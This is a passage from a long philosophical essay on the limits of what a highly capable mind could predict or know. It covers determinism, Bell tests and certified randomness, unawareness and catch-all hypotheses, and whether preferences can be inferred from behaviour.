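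In *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, Werndl (2009) proved that many deterministic systems look random to anyone who can distinguish only finitely many states, however large that number is. She also proved that for every random process there is a deterministic system that gives the same predictions. You can construct one by treating the entire sequence of outcomes, past and future, as the present state of the world, with a rule that moves through the sequence one outcome at a time.

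Werndl calls this construction a cheat, because you have to put the answers in by hand. But some deterministic systems that scientists use can also look perfectly random. One is a ball moving without friction among round obstacles, much like Heninger's pinball. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov expected the deterministic and random models used in science to differ in how much new information they produce over time. He couldn't prove it, and others later found that many Newtonian systems also produce new information, as random systems do.

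### Choosing between the descriptions

Werndl argues in *Determinism and Indeterminism* that when a deterministic model and a random one give the same predictions, we can still have reason to prefer one over the other. If ever finer observations kept revealing new states, the deterministic model would be better, because the random one doesn't contain those states. If there were no finer states to find, the random model would be better.

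With the instruments we have now, we may not know which of these is true. Werndl then appeals to indirect evidence. Galileo's theory of falling bodies makes no predictions about planets, yet data about planets support it, because Newton's theory explains both. Similarly, the deterministic model of the ball among the obstacles follows from Newtonian mechanics, which is supported by evidence from many other systems. The random model doesn't follow from any such theory, so she prefers the deterministic one.

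This is convincing for the ball but less helpful for atoms, because *On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (Werndl, 2011) leaves aside quantum theory, the well-supported general theory of atoms. Physicists who accept all of quantum theory's predictions still disagree about whether the world it describes is deterministic.

Even Newtonian mechanics may not be deterministic. Norton, whose ant could not tell a flat sheet from a cylinder, also imagined a small mass at rest on the very top of a specially shaped dome. If r is its distance from the top, Newton's second law for this dome becomes

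acceleration = √r

The mass can stay at the top forever. But it can also stay there until any time T and then slide off, so that at a later time t

r = (t − T)⁴ / 144

This motion obeys the same law at every moment, and nothing pushes the mass at time T. Laplace's intellect could not predict when the mass would start to move. It could not even give the odds, because Newton's laws assign no probabilities to the different values of T.

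Some philosophers reply that a real dome would bend under the weight, which would restore determinism. As Werndl points out, we have no evidence that anything in nature behaves like the mass on the dome, so the indeterminism is probably a feature of the equations rather than of the world.

### Whether determinism belongs to the world or to the model

*Does Chance Hide Necessity* (2014) argues for determinism from examples like the baker's map. Computers simulate chance with deterministic programs. If some chance events have hidden deterministic causes, perhaps all of them do, and the world then contains only one kind of event. This is a reason to take determinism seriously, but apparent regularity could equally hide chance. The pressure in a tire, for example, is steady because the irregular impacts of countless molecules average out.

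Nolland (2025), in *Determinism and Indeterminism as Model Artefacts*, thinks that we may not have to choose between the deterministic and random descriptions of the raisin. Both allow the same sequences of left and right and give each sequence the same probability. The deterministic description puts all the information that selects the actual sequence in the raisin's exact starting point, while the random one adds it step by step. Neither explains why this sequence occurred instead of another. Nolland concludes that our evidence mainly supports what the two descriptions have in common, and that the difference between them may exist only in our models. He allows that there may still be a fact about which is right.

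That seems sensible advice about what to believe, but predicting the raisin depends on where the information that selects the outcome is. A better instrument might read that information if it is in the starting point, but there is none to read if each outcome happens by chance.

### A game that no plan can win

In 1964 the physicist John Bell found a way to test whether certain kinds of hidden information could account for quantum events. The test can be described as a game.

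Two players sit in separate rooms, and a referee tosses a coin in each. Each player sees only the coin in their own room and has to answer yes or no. The players win if their answers match, except when both coins land tails, in which case they win only if their answers differ. They can agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate during the game.

Suppose they have a plan that wins whenever at least one coin lands heads. The first player's answer to heads must then match both of the second player's answers, and the second player's answer to heads must match both of the first player's. All four planned answers are therefore the same, so the players lose when both coins land tails. No plan can win in more than three of the four cases, and choosing between plans at random doesn't help, so the players can win at most 75% of the time.

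Physicists usually express this limit as the CHSH score, named after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt:

S = E(heads, heads) + E(heads, tails) + E(tails, heads) − E(tails, tails)

For a given pair of coins, E is the fraction of answers that match minus the fraction that differ. If all four pairs are equally common, S is 8 times the winning rate minus 4, so S is 2 when the winning rate is 75%.

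Quantum theory allows a higher score if the players share two entangled particles, whose results are connected in a way that you can't describe by giving each particle its own quantum state. Each player measures their particle in one of two directions, depending on the coin, and answers according to the result. With the best directions, they win about 85% of the time, which gives a score of 2√2, or about 2.83.

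If the particles had left their source with instructions for every measurement, they would be like players with a plan, and the score could not exceed 2. Physicists call such instructions local hidden variables, "local" because the result in one room doesn't depend on which measurement someone makes in the other.

Experiments have repeatedly scored above 2. In a convincing test, each measurement must finish before light could carry a message from one room to the other. In *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*, physicists at ETH Zurich used two superconducting circuits at opposite ends of a 30-meter link. The average score over more than a million trials was 2.0747, give or take 0.0033. That is only slightly above 2, but with so many trials, the probability of getting such a result from local hidden variables was less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁸.

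### How determinism survives

These experiments refute local hidden variables, but determinism can survive in other forms.

In Bohmian mechanics, which the American physicist David Bohm proposed in 1952, every particle always has an exact position, and a quantum wave guides its movement deterministically. The theory exceeds Bell's limit because what someone does to one particle can instantly affect how the other moves, however far apart they are, as if one player's answer could depend on the coin in the other room.

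Nobody can use this to send a message or predict a result, because nobody can know the positions accurately enough. The theory assumes that they are distributed according to the usual quantum odds. Measuring a particle's position more precisely also changes the wave, and the usual odds then apply to whatever you measure next. A better instrument would help someone watching the raisin, but it would not help here, because every instrument in a Bohmian world consists of particles that obey the same theory. Laplace's intellect could predict everything because it is stipulated to know all the positions, but a highly capable mind would have to measure them and so could not beat the quantum odds.

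On the many-worlds view, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett, the quantum wave is a complete description of the world. It develops deterministically, and every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world with its own copy of the observer. Bell's argument doesn't rule out this view, because it assumes that each measurement has a single result.

A highly capable mind could calculate all the branches in advance, but it couldn't predict which result it would see, because it would have a successor seeing each one. After the measurement, a successor that hadn't yet looked at the result would be like one of Lewis's two gods, who knows everything about the world except which god he is. Defenders of the view have to explain what it means for a result to have an 85% probability when every result is certain to happen.

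Superdeterminism keeps hidden variables local by denying that the coins are independent of the players' plan. On this view, causes in the distant past arranged both the particles' instructions and the experimenters' choices so that they fit together. No Bell test can refute this, because whatever chooses the measurements might be part of the arrangement, including Bell's own examples of Swiss lottery machines and physicists with apparent free will. *About possible extensions of quantum theory* (Ghirardi and Romano, 2013) quotes Bell as calling such an arrangement "even more mind boggling" than faster-than-light influences.

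Shimony, Clauser and Horne objected that the same suspicion would make every experiment worthless. A drug trial, for example, couldn't show whether the drug works if the coin tosses that assign patients to it might be matched to who would have recovered anyway. Superdeterminists also have to explain why the score isn't higher. Players who know both coins in advance can win every time, which gives a score of 4, but the maximum in quantum theory is 2.83.

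### Whether anyone could improve on the quantum odds

Bell's theorem excludes one kind of hidden variable. Colbeck and Renner (2011), in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*, claim something much more general, which is that no additional information of any kind could improve the predictions. Let X be the result of a measurement, A the measurement someone chooses, and Ξ any information that quantum theory leaves out. They argue that, for a particle in a given quantum state,

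P(X | A, Ξ) = P(X | A)

so that learning Ξ would not change the odds of any result.

This applies only to someone who already knows the full quantum state, and a highly capable mind might know it better than we do. For example, if all you know about a photon is that it came from an ordinary lamp, your best estimate is an even chance that it will pass through a polarizing filter. Someone who knows that it has just passed through an identical filter, turned the same way, can be nearly certain that it will pass through this one too. Colbeck and Renner claim that once you know the full quantum state, no further information would improve your predictions.

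Their proof extends Bell's game to more than two directions per room. The directions are spread over half a circle and alternate between the two rooms. Entangled particles almost always give the same result in neighboring directions. The first and last directions point almost opposite ways, so their results almost always differ.

Suppose that, given some extra information, the chance of "yes" in the first direction is 75%. The second direction almost always gives the same result as the first, so its chance must also be about 75%. The same goes for the third direction, and so on to the last. But the last direction almost always gives the opposite result from the first, so its chance must also be about 25%. Only a starting chance of about 50% avoids this contradiction.

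If each room has N directions, the chances of an exception along the fan add up to

I = 2N sin²(π/4N)

and someone with the extra information could be right at most 1/2 + I/2 of the time, on average:

| Directions per room | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79.3% |
| 3 | 70.1% |
| 10 | 56.2% |
| 100 | 50.6% |

So even a perfect score of 2.83 in the ordinary game would be consistent with a theory that was right 75% of the time. With three directions per room, the quantum predictions rule that theory out. Real experiments can't lower the limit to 50%, because noise adds exceptions at each step.

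Colbeck and Renner then extend the argument from measurements with even odds to measurements on any fully known quantum state. The mathematical physicist Klaas Landsman reworked the proof in 2015 and found that he had to add technical assumptions whose physical meaning was unclear.

### What counts as a free choice

The argument about the fan assumes that the chance of "yes" in one room doesn't depend on the direction someone chooses in the other. Colbeck and Renner derive this from an assumption about free choice. They assume that an experimenter can choose a measurement that is uncorrelated with anything outside the choice's future light cone, which contains everything a signal from the choice could reach without travelling faster than light. In Bohmian mechanics, a distant result can depend on the choice, so they conclude that the theory violates this assumption.

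Ghirardi and Romano think this confuses freedom with the absence of distant effects, which is what Colbeck and Renner really assume. A Bohmian experimenter can turn the dial however she likes, independently of the state of the particles, and her choice is still free even though it has effects far away. Ghirardi and Romano conclude that a theory with better predictions is possible in principle, although they say its hidden variables can't be fully accessible.

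They seem right about free choice, but their point about access matters more to a highly capable mind, which can predict only from information it can get. Suppose the mind read the extra information before anyone chose a direction, and then predicted the results better than quantum theory does. By the argument about the fan, its odds for the results in one room would have to change with the direction chosen in the other. From enough results, it could work out what someone far away had just chosen before a light signal could arrive from there.

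So if the quantum predictions are correct and people's choices of what to measure are independent of the particles, no mind could beat the quantum odds for entangled particles in this way unless signals could travel faster than light. This is also true in a Bohmian world, where the particles' positions determine every result but nobody can learn them in time to predict it.

### Certified randomness

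You can't tell whether numbers were unpredictable by examining them. A published book of random digits might pass every statistical test, but anyone who owns a copy can look up the next digit. Someone who could see the raisin's exact position would have the same advantage over someone who could see only whether it was on the left or the right.

A Bell test can do better, because a score above 2 means that the results weren't set in advance by properties the particles carried with them. A public randomness beacon in Colorado, described in *Nature* in 2025, uses Bell tests to certify its numbers and succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts.

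But such tests usually assume that the measurement choices were perfectly random. *Device-Independent Randomness Amplification* (Kulikov, Storz and colleagues, 2024) showed that the choices can be slightly predictable. The experiment, at ETH Zurich, used two qubits, which are quantum systems with two basic states, in refrigerators 30 meters apart. The calculation allowed for an adversary who could guess each choice correctly up to 50.75% of the time, using any information, including the earlier choices. It therefore used a stricter version of Bell's limit, which the results also exceeded.

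The team ran 1,342,177,280 trials in about nine hours. The average CHSH score was 2.271, which means the qubits won the game about 78% of the time. The team then combined the results with more of the weakly random bits to extract 20,431,465 bits that were perfectly random except for a failure probability of one in a trillion. These figures come from the preprint. Ivezic (2026), in *ETH Zurich’s “Perfect Randomness”*, gives the output in the published *Nature* version as 45,025,658 bits. He adds that no classical procedure can turn a single weak source into a perfect one, as Miklos Santha and Umesh Vazirani proved in 1986.

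The university's press release, which appears in The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Say They've Achieved Perfect Randomness* (2026), calls this perfect randomness. The claim is that no one could have predicted the bits, which leaves open whether anything determined them. If Bohmian mechanics is true, the particles' positions determined every bit in advance.

The experiment also needs choices that are at least partly unpredictable. If superdeterminism is true, hidden causes could have fixed every choice, rather than only giving an adversary an advantage of 0.75 percentage points, and the certificate would be worthless. Colbeck and Renner suggest that a device able to guess experimenters' choices before they made them would refute the assumption of free choice. A highly capable mind could try to build one, but if it failed, the causes might still exist and be hidden from it too.

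## Possibilities a mind has not thought of

A physicist who gives superdeterminism a credence of one in a million can still change her mind if the right evidence turns up. A doctor in 1948 had no credence in AIDS to revise, because she had never thought of such a disease. If she had met a patient who had it, his symptoms would only have raised her credence in diseases she already knew.

This is unawareness, which differs from ordinary ignorance because the doctor didn't know that she didn't know what AIDS was. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) points out that she would have realized this if someone had asked her what AIDS was.

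### Why the standard model has no room for it

Economists usually describe what a person knows with a list of states, each a complete description of one way the world might be. Let P(ω) be the states that she considers possible when the true state is ω. She knows that an event E has happened if it happens in all of them:

K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

Dekel and colleagues adapt an example from Sherlock Holmes. A dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at intruding dogs. One night both are silent, so Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson doesn't see what the silence means, and still thinks a man, a dog or nobody may have come. He doesn't know that a man came, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know, so he seems to be unaware of the possibility. But in this model Watson is also aware that he is unaware of it. That is absurd, because anyone who can name a possibility is no longer overlooking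 it.

The fault turns out to be general. Dekel and colleagues assume three things about someone who is unaware of a possibility:

- She doesn't know that it has happened, and doesn't know that she doesn't know.
- She can't know that she is unaware of that particular possibility.
- She is also unaware of being unaware of it.

By the third assumption, the doctor is unaware of being unaware of AIDS. By the first, she then doesn't know that she doesn't know that she is unaware of AIDS. But by the second, "she doesn't know that she is unaware of AIDS" is true in every state. The standard model treats statements that are true in exactly the same states as the same statement, so this one is equivalent to "it is raining or it isn't". The doctor therefore doesn't know that it is raining or it isn't.

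Standard models usually assume that everyone knows such trivial truths, so nobody in them can be unaware of anything. If we instead assume that people know trivial truths only about things they are aware of, then anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) allows for unawareness by using many lists of states, some with a richer vocabulary than others. If a list's vocabulary doesn't include AIDS, "this patient has AIDS" is neither true nor false in its states. A person is unaware of an event if all the states she considers possible come from a list that leaves it out. In the paper's example, the owner of a firm knows that it might face a lawsuit but has never thought of an invention that would make it more valuable, while a buyer has thought of the invention but not of the lawsuit. Both can be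 rational and never certain of anything false, and each can still expect to gain from the sale at the other's expense.

The theorem may prove less than its title suggests. In *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, Fritz and Lederman (2015) object that the theorem requires its three assumptions to hold in every state, including states included only to represent what someone thinks possible. If the assumptions have to hold only in the states that represent real situations, an ordinary model with three states can represent someone who is unaware of something.

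Fritz and Lederman also distinguish attending to a possibility, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it. The police inspector in the original Holmes story understood at once what Holmes meant about the silent dog, so he had only failed to attend to the possibility. A medieval doctor had no concept of a virus. A highly capable mind would rarely overlook a possibility it had the concepts for, so when it was unaware of one, it would usually be because it lacked the concepts, as the doctor did.

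### Fitch's argument

You can know that there are possibilities you haven't thought of, but you can't know that you haven't thought of a particular one. The American logician Frederic Fitch published a similar argument about truths in 1963. Let p be the statement that a certain jar holds an even number of grains of rice, and suppose that p is true but nobody ever counts the grains.

1. It is true that p, and that nobody ever knows p.
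2. If somebody knew all of line 1, she would know p, because p is part of it.
3. But nobody can know something false, so line 1 would have to be true, and nobody would know p.
4. Lines 2 and 3 contradict each other, so nobody can know line 1, although it is true.

A highly capable mind could count the rice, but that would make line 1 false. If there is a truth that nobody ever knows, there is also a truth that nobody could know, however intelligent they were.

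According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002), the argument came from an anonymous referee in 1945, whom researchers identified sixty years later as the logician Alonzo Church. Its conclusion is that if every truth is knowable, then every truth is known, which threatens any philosophy that holds that every truth is knowable. Timothy Williamson suggested that philosophers who hold this view could adopt intuitionistic logic, in which showing that a statement can't be false doesn't prove it true. They would then have to accept that no truth is unknown, but not that every truth is known. They would also have to accept that if nobody ever knows that the number of grains in a pile of rice is even, then it isn't even, which seems wrong. Philosophers still disagree about whether the argument fails, and where.

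If the argument is sound, the limit it sets is narrow. Nobody can know both a fact and that everyone is ignorant of it, but the argument doesn't rule out knowing the number of grains or any other ordinary fact.

### Leaving room for something else

A mind can prepare for what it hasn't thought of by reserving some credence for "something else". The statistician George Barnard told his colleague Leonard Savage that this was necessary, in a discussion published in 1962 and reposted as *The "catch-all" factor* (2015). Probabilities have to add up to one, which requires a list of every hypothesis that might explain the data, and Barnard didn't think anyone could make such a list. Abner Shimony, a philosopher and one of the physicists behind the CHSH score, called the unlisted remainder the catch-all hypothesis.

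The catch-all hypothesis that "something else" is true makes no definite predictions. Suppose you give a theory a credence of 90% and the catch-all 10%, and then see a result that had a probability of only 1% if the theory is true. To update, you also need the result's probability if the catch-all is true. Setting it at 50% raises your credence in the catch-all to 85%, while setting it at 0.01% lowers your credence to 0.1%. You can't work out the right probability, because you don't know what the "something else" is.

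Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, assign a set of probabilities, instead of a single one, to the catch-all, the hypothesis that the truth is some theory nobody has thought of yet. This avoids false precision, but it also turns the credence in every known theory into a range. Two known theories can still be compared definitely, because the catch-all doesn't affect the likelihood ratio between them. When someone thinks of a new theory, they split the catch-all into that theory and a smaller catch-all.

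Bayesians can normally prove that someone who gives the true hypothesis some credence from the start will eventually predict as well as if she knew it was true. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that this guarantee fails for Wenmackers and Romeijn's version of Bayesianism, in which the true hypothesis may be added late. The paper then repairs their method so that a form of the guarantee holds.

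### Counting what turned up once

Sometimes experience can tell you how much credence to reserve. Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked together on breaking German codes during the Second World War, found a way to estimate the unseen from the seen, which Good published in 1953. Suppose you have trapped 1,000 moths in a wood, and 40 species have turned up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is

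n₁ / N = 40 / 1,000 = 4%

where n₁ is the number of species seen once and N is the number of moths. To see why, suppose that the moths arrived in random order, so that each was equally likely to come last. Forty of them have no companion of their own species. The chance that the last moth was new when it arrived is therefore 40 in 1,000, and the next moth will arrive in nearly the same conditions.

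The same calculation works for causes. If 40 of the last 1,000 engine failures had a cause that no other failure shared, a mechanic should expect about a 4% chance that the next failure's cause won't be on her list. She can make this estimate without imagining the cause, which is why the method is so useful for possibilities she hasn't thought of.

But the estimate doesn't show what the new cause will be or how much damage it will do. It also holds only if the sampling conditions stay the same. If the moth trap uses a lamp, species that avoid light will never enter it, and the 4% doesn't include them. If you move the trap to a desert, nearly every moth may be new. More computing power wouldn't correct the figure unless the mind also knew how the trap selects moths.

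### When a new option appears

When someone thinks of a new possibility, any credence they give it has to be taken from other possibilities. Bayesian updating normally shrinks the list of possibilities by ruling some out. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) examines how beliefs should change when the list grows. For example, when Columbus set out for India, he presumably considered that he might arrive, turn back or drown, but he could not have considered that he might find a new continent.

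They answer that the old possibilities should lose credence in proportion, so that the ratios between them stay the same. If you gave two possibilities credences of 2/3 and 1/3, and a new one gets 0.1, the old ones fall to 0.6 and 0.3. If you later rule out the new one, ordinary updating returns them to 2/3 and 1/3.

Karni and Vierø apply the same rule when people find that something they had dismissed can happen. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever, a connection the doctors hadn't conceived of.

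The rule doesn't determine how much credence a new possibility should get. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø (2016) describe people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine, and who assign a credence and even a value to doing so. Such a person has set aside credence for a new possibility, but still has to decide how much of it to use.

Keeping the ratios can also be wrong. In an example from the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair and aren't merely good friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning your surprise party, which you had never thought of. Good friends might well do that, so friendship now explains what you saw better than it did before, and you should think it more likely relative to an affair.

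In Anna Mahtani's counterexample, you are staying in a flat that your friend rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear someone singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be either of them. Then you realise that there may be a second tenant, and give a credence of 0.2 to that person being the singer. If you keep the ratio of your friend to the landlord, each gets 0.4, so the singer is now more likely to be a tenant than the landlord. If you keep the ratio of tenants to the landlord, the landlord stays at 0.5 and your friend drops to 0.3. Both ratios were one to one before, and you can't keep both. The counterexample doesn't depend on new explanations of old evidence.

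Reverse Bayesianism therefore seems right when the new possibility is unrelated to the old ones. For example, the possibility of a new continent doesn't affect how likely drowning is compared with turning back. To use the rule in other cases, you have to decide which ratios to keep, because the rule doesn't specify them.

### Theories that nobody had thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of the theories that later replaced theirs, even when those later theories fitted the evidence of the time about as well. Charles Darwin, for example, thought that each part of a parent's body sends out tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive cells and grow into the same part of the child. According to Stanford, it didn't occur to Darwin that parent and child might instead be alike because both grew from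 hereditary material passed down the family.

Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, as a detective rules out suspects. This method fails if nobody has thought of the true theory. Stanford concludes that we shouldn't believe our best fundamental theories, since there are probably serious alternatives that nobody has thought of.

Realists, who think successful theories are at least roughly true, reply that the past is a poor guide to today's science because there are far more scientists now and they have tested current theories much more severely. An idea that escaped Darwin might also occur to a colleague, as it did to his cousin Francis Galton. Stanford answers that modern science may explore less widely, because grants and peer review reward work that stays close to accepted theories.

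New theories usually preserve much of what the old ones got right. Newton did not conceive of curved spacetime, but his law of gravity still predicts where an apple will land. A mind with a badly incomplete list of theories can therefore be right about a great deal. Its mistakes would come in conditions unlike any it has tested and in its claims about what the world is made of.

### A list of every program

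A highly capable mind might seem to avoid this problem. If it used Solomonoff induction, it would start with every computer program, including those that model curved spacetime. Stanford's examples would then be failures of human imagination that greater capability could overcome.

But the list leaves out hypotheses that no program can compute. Suppose you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit and then run it. In a suitable programming language, the probability that it eventually stops is a definite number, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin called Ω. No program can print all the binary digits of Ω. If a distant star flashed those digits, Solomonoff's method could never predict the flashes appreciably better than guessing, even though a simple rule fixed every one.

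The mind could still think of this possibility, since the last paragraph describes it, but most uncomputable sequences can't be described. Any language has only as many finite sentences as there are whole numbers, and Georg Cantor proved that there are more endless sequences of 0s and 1s than that. This loss matters less than it may seem, because nearly all of those sequences look like coin tosses, and giving 0 and 1 even odds for the next digit is the best anyone could do. We also have no evidence that any law of nature is uncomputable.

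A more practical difficulty is that the mind can't confirm that its list of possibilities contains the truth. No rules define what counts as a possible world, so the mind can't prove that it has listed them all, as it can with the legal moves in a chess position.

Failed predictions can be a sign that a mind has missed a possibility. If none of the ten causes a mechanic knows fits a failure well, the mechanic should suspect an eleventh. The list of programs gives a weaker warning, since some program fits any finite record. If the shortest program that fits kept growing as fast as the data, the star might be flashing the digits of Ω, or it might be flashing at random. When a search stops finding new ideas, it may have found them all or may be unable to reach the rest.

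### Choosing without a complete list

One overlooked consequence can make a seemingly good plan a bad one. For this reason, DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that the aim of doing the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time, gives us no reason to prefer one plan to another.

His argument starts from expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Since we can describe outcomes only roughly, and some not at all, he thinks we should use a set of probability distributions instead of choosing one arbitrarily. One plan is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. For example, a plan that gains 10 units in one of two scenarios and loses 10 in the other is worth 6 units if the first scenario has a probability of 0.8, but −6 if it has a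 probability of 0.2. Someone who can't justify either probability over the other can't say whether the plan is better than doing nothing.

DiGiovanni's main example is research on keeping control of AI systems. It might make an AI takeover less likely, or more likely by making companies complacent. His illustrative range for its effect on the probability of one such outcome runs from a decrease of 2 percentage points to an increase of 1. He admits he invented the numbers and says we have no grounds for more precise ones.

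DiGiovanni argues that the consequences we know of are a biased sample, so we can't use them to estimate the unknown ones as we could with the moths. People who like to act may think more readily of ways acting would help, and everyone hears mostly from their own circle. We don't know which way the overall bias runs, so we can't correct for it or assume that it cancels out.

This is a good objection to confident estimates, but it supports suspending judgment only if the range of reasonable probabilities is very wide. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that no clear line separates decisions we understand well enough to trust our best guess from those we don't, and argues that a best guess can be justified in at least some contrived cases. DiGiovanni himself doesn't extend his conclusion to local goals, where overlooked consequences are less likely to outweigh the ones we can see.

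*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* examines his later formulation, in which preferring a plan requires expecting a better-informed version of ourselves to judge it better. It points out that we might arrive at that expectation indirectly. For example, a patient can have good reason to expect a specialist to recommend surgery without being able to list everything the specialist would consider.

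DiGiovanni thinks our descriptions of the future stay rough partly because we can keep track of only a few features at once. A highly capable mind with unlimited memory would avoid that part of the problem, but it would still have to ask where its ideas came from. If it had learned them all from human writing, it might share our blind spots, and thinking longer about the same writing might not reveal them. It could look for ideas in other ways, as a moth collector can put out fruit as well as a lamp. If the fruit attracted many species that the lamp had missed, the collector would know that her first list was badly incomplete. Even if it attracted no new species, there could still be moths that avoid both.

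## What can be learned about other people's preferences

Anyone who tries to help other people has to find out what they want. A preference here means a person's ranking of outcomes, which can differ from what she chooses and from what she feels. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes she could quit. You could predict every cigarette she smokes and still be wrong about what she wants.

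Economists and computer scientists both try to infer people's preferences from their choices. In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a machine a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the machine looks for the behavior that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the reward function from observed behavior. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published use, in which researchers inferred travelers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. Recommendations based on those preferences improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24%.

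Travelers mostly know where they are going and want to get there. Without some assumption like this about how wants lead to actions, their trips would not reveal their preferences.

### Three people who act alike

Suppose a highly capable mind knows exactly what Ann would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether it could then work out what she wants. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns what she wants into what she does, and contains all her skill and all her biases. If π is her conduct in every situation, then

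p(R) = π

The mind knows π and has to find both p and R, which is like having to find two numbers when you know only their sum. If Ann drinks tea every morning and never coffee, at least three explanations fit:

- She wants tea and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants to avoid tea and gets everything exactly wrong.
- She wants nothing and drinks tea out of habit.

All three work for any behavior. The first gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else, and its planner always picks the highest reward. The second makes those rewards negative, and its planner always picks the lowest. The third sets every reward to zero, and its planner ignores rewards and produces π.

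The second explanation is a case of something more general. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

So even if the mind found the right explanation of Ann, an explanation in which she wanted the exact opposite would also fit her behavior. Watching her longer wouldn't help, because the mind already knows what she would do in every situation.

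Every reward function fits Ann's conduct, since the third kind of planner produces π whatever the rewards are. Acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem either. Whatever the mind does on Ann's behalf, under some reward function that fits her conduct the result is at least half as bad as the worst mistake it could have made.

Sometimes both explanations of a person's behavior involve ordinary goals, unlike the implausible idea that Ann perfectly defeats her own. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob can beat it only if he holds both of the remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win his money and have judged from the odds that he doesn't have the tens. Or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win a big pot, having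 judged from his confidence that he does.

### Why simplicity doesn't choose the right explanation

A preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the one on which Ann always defeats herself, even though it sounds contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity as Solomonoff induction does, by the length of the shortest program for it. Any explanation of Ann has to be enough to produce her conduct, so it can't be much simpler than the conduct itself. A few lines of code turn a program for her conduct into any of the three explanations on the list, so these are among the simplest there are. Adding two minus signs turns the right explanation into its opposite and makes it hardly any longer.

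This depends on the programming language, as it does with Newton's and Einstein's theories, and the argument assumes that nobody has designed a language to favor the right explanation of Ann. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't favor the right explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right explanation is more complicated than the three simple ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation of a shopper's behavior would have to separate how much she wanted the chocolate from how much the digits influenced her, but we can observe only the price she paid. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them,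 so separating the two probably requires information that isn't in her behavior.

This seems plausible, but the result about opposites is more worrying and doesn't depend on it. Even if the right explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be nearly as simple.

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the mind needs normative assumptions. These are assumptions about what people are likely to want, or about what counts as roughly rational behavior, that nobody can deduce from observation alone. One example is that people don't systematically work against their own goals. We judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree, so we must already share such assumptions.

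Their theorem is about behavior, but a highly capable mind could also look inside Alice's head. If she were a computer program, its code might show whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behavior. That would reveal which goal she had, if the variable named "cards" really stood for the cards. Brain signals have no labels, but a mind that could trace which of Alice's changed with the cards and which with Bob's face would have a good idea of what they stood for. It would still have to assume that certain brain states counted as wanting something, but that assumption would be much less doubtful than the one it would need if it had only her behavior.

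### Assuming particular mistakes

Researchers often make progress by assuming that people make particular kinds of mistakes. Evans and colleagues considered false beliefs and a form of impatience called hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward that is d days away is worth only

1 / (1 + kd)

of its full value, where k measures how impatient the person is. If k is 1, someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 feels like $55. But she also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes she will change her mind and take the $100.

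In one set of simulations, people walk through a small town to get lunch. Alice heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, but it passes a donut shop, and she gives in and eats there instead. Beth has the same tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. A program that allows for such temptation can infer that both would rather eat at the café.

The researchers then gave the program data on one person who chose donuts twice and the café once. It calculated a 59% probability that she preferred the café, whereas a program that allowed only for random mistakes inferred that she preferred donuts. When the researchers asked 50 people the same question, 54% said she preferred the café.

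That is 27 people out of 50, which could easily be an even split. A stronger result came from an experiment in which people wrote their own explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk without knowing what she liked or believed. The three most common kinds of explanation were also the three that the program rated highest. This shows that the program's interpretations of people match those that other people make, but it doesn't show that they are right. The people who wrote the program supplied the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind.

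Sometimes the safest assumption is about what people want. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that assumed a server wants to win the game. By also placing some restrictions on what the players might believe, the researchers could infer from the direction of the serves how the players thought each serve would affect their chances. Few other human activities have a goal as clear as winning at tennis.

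### What more observation can settle

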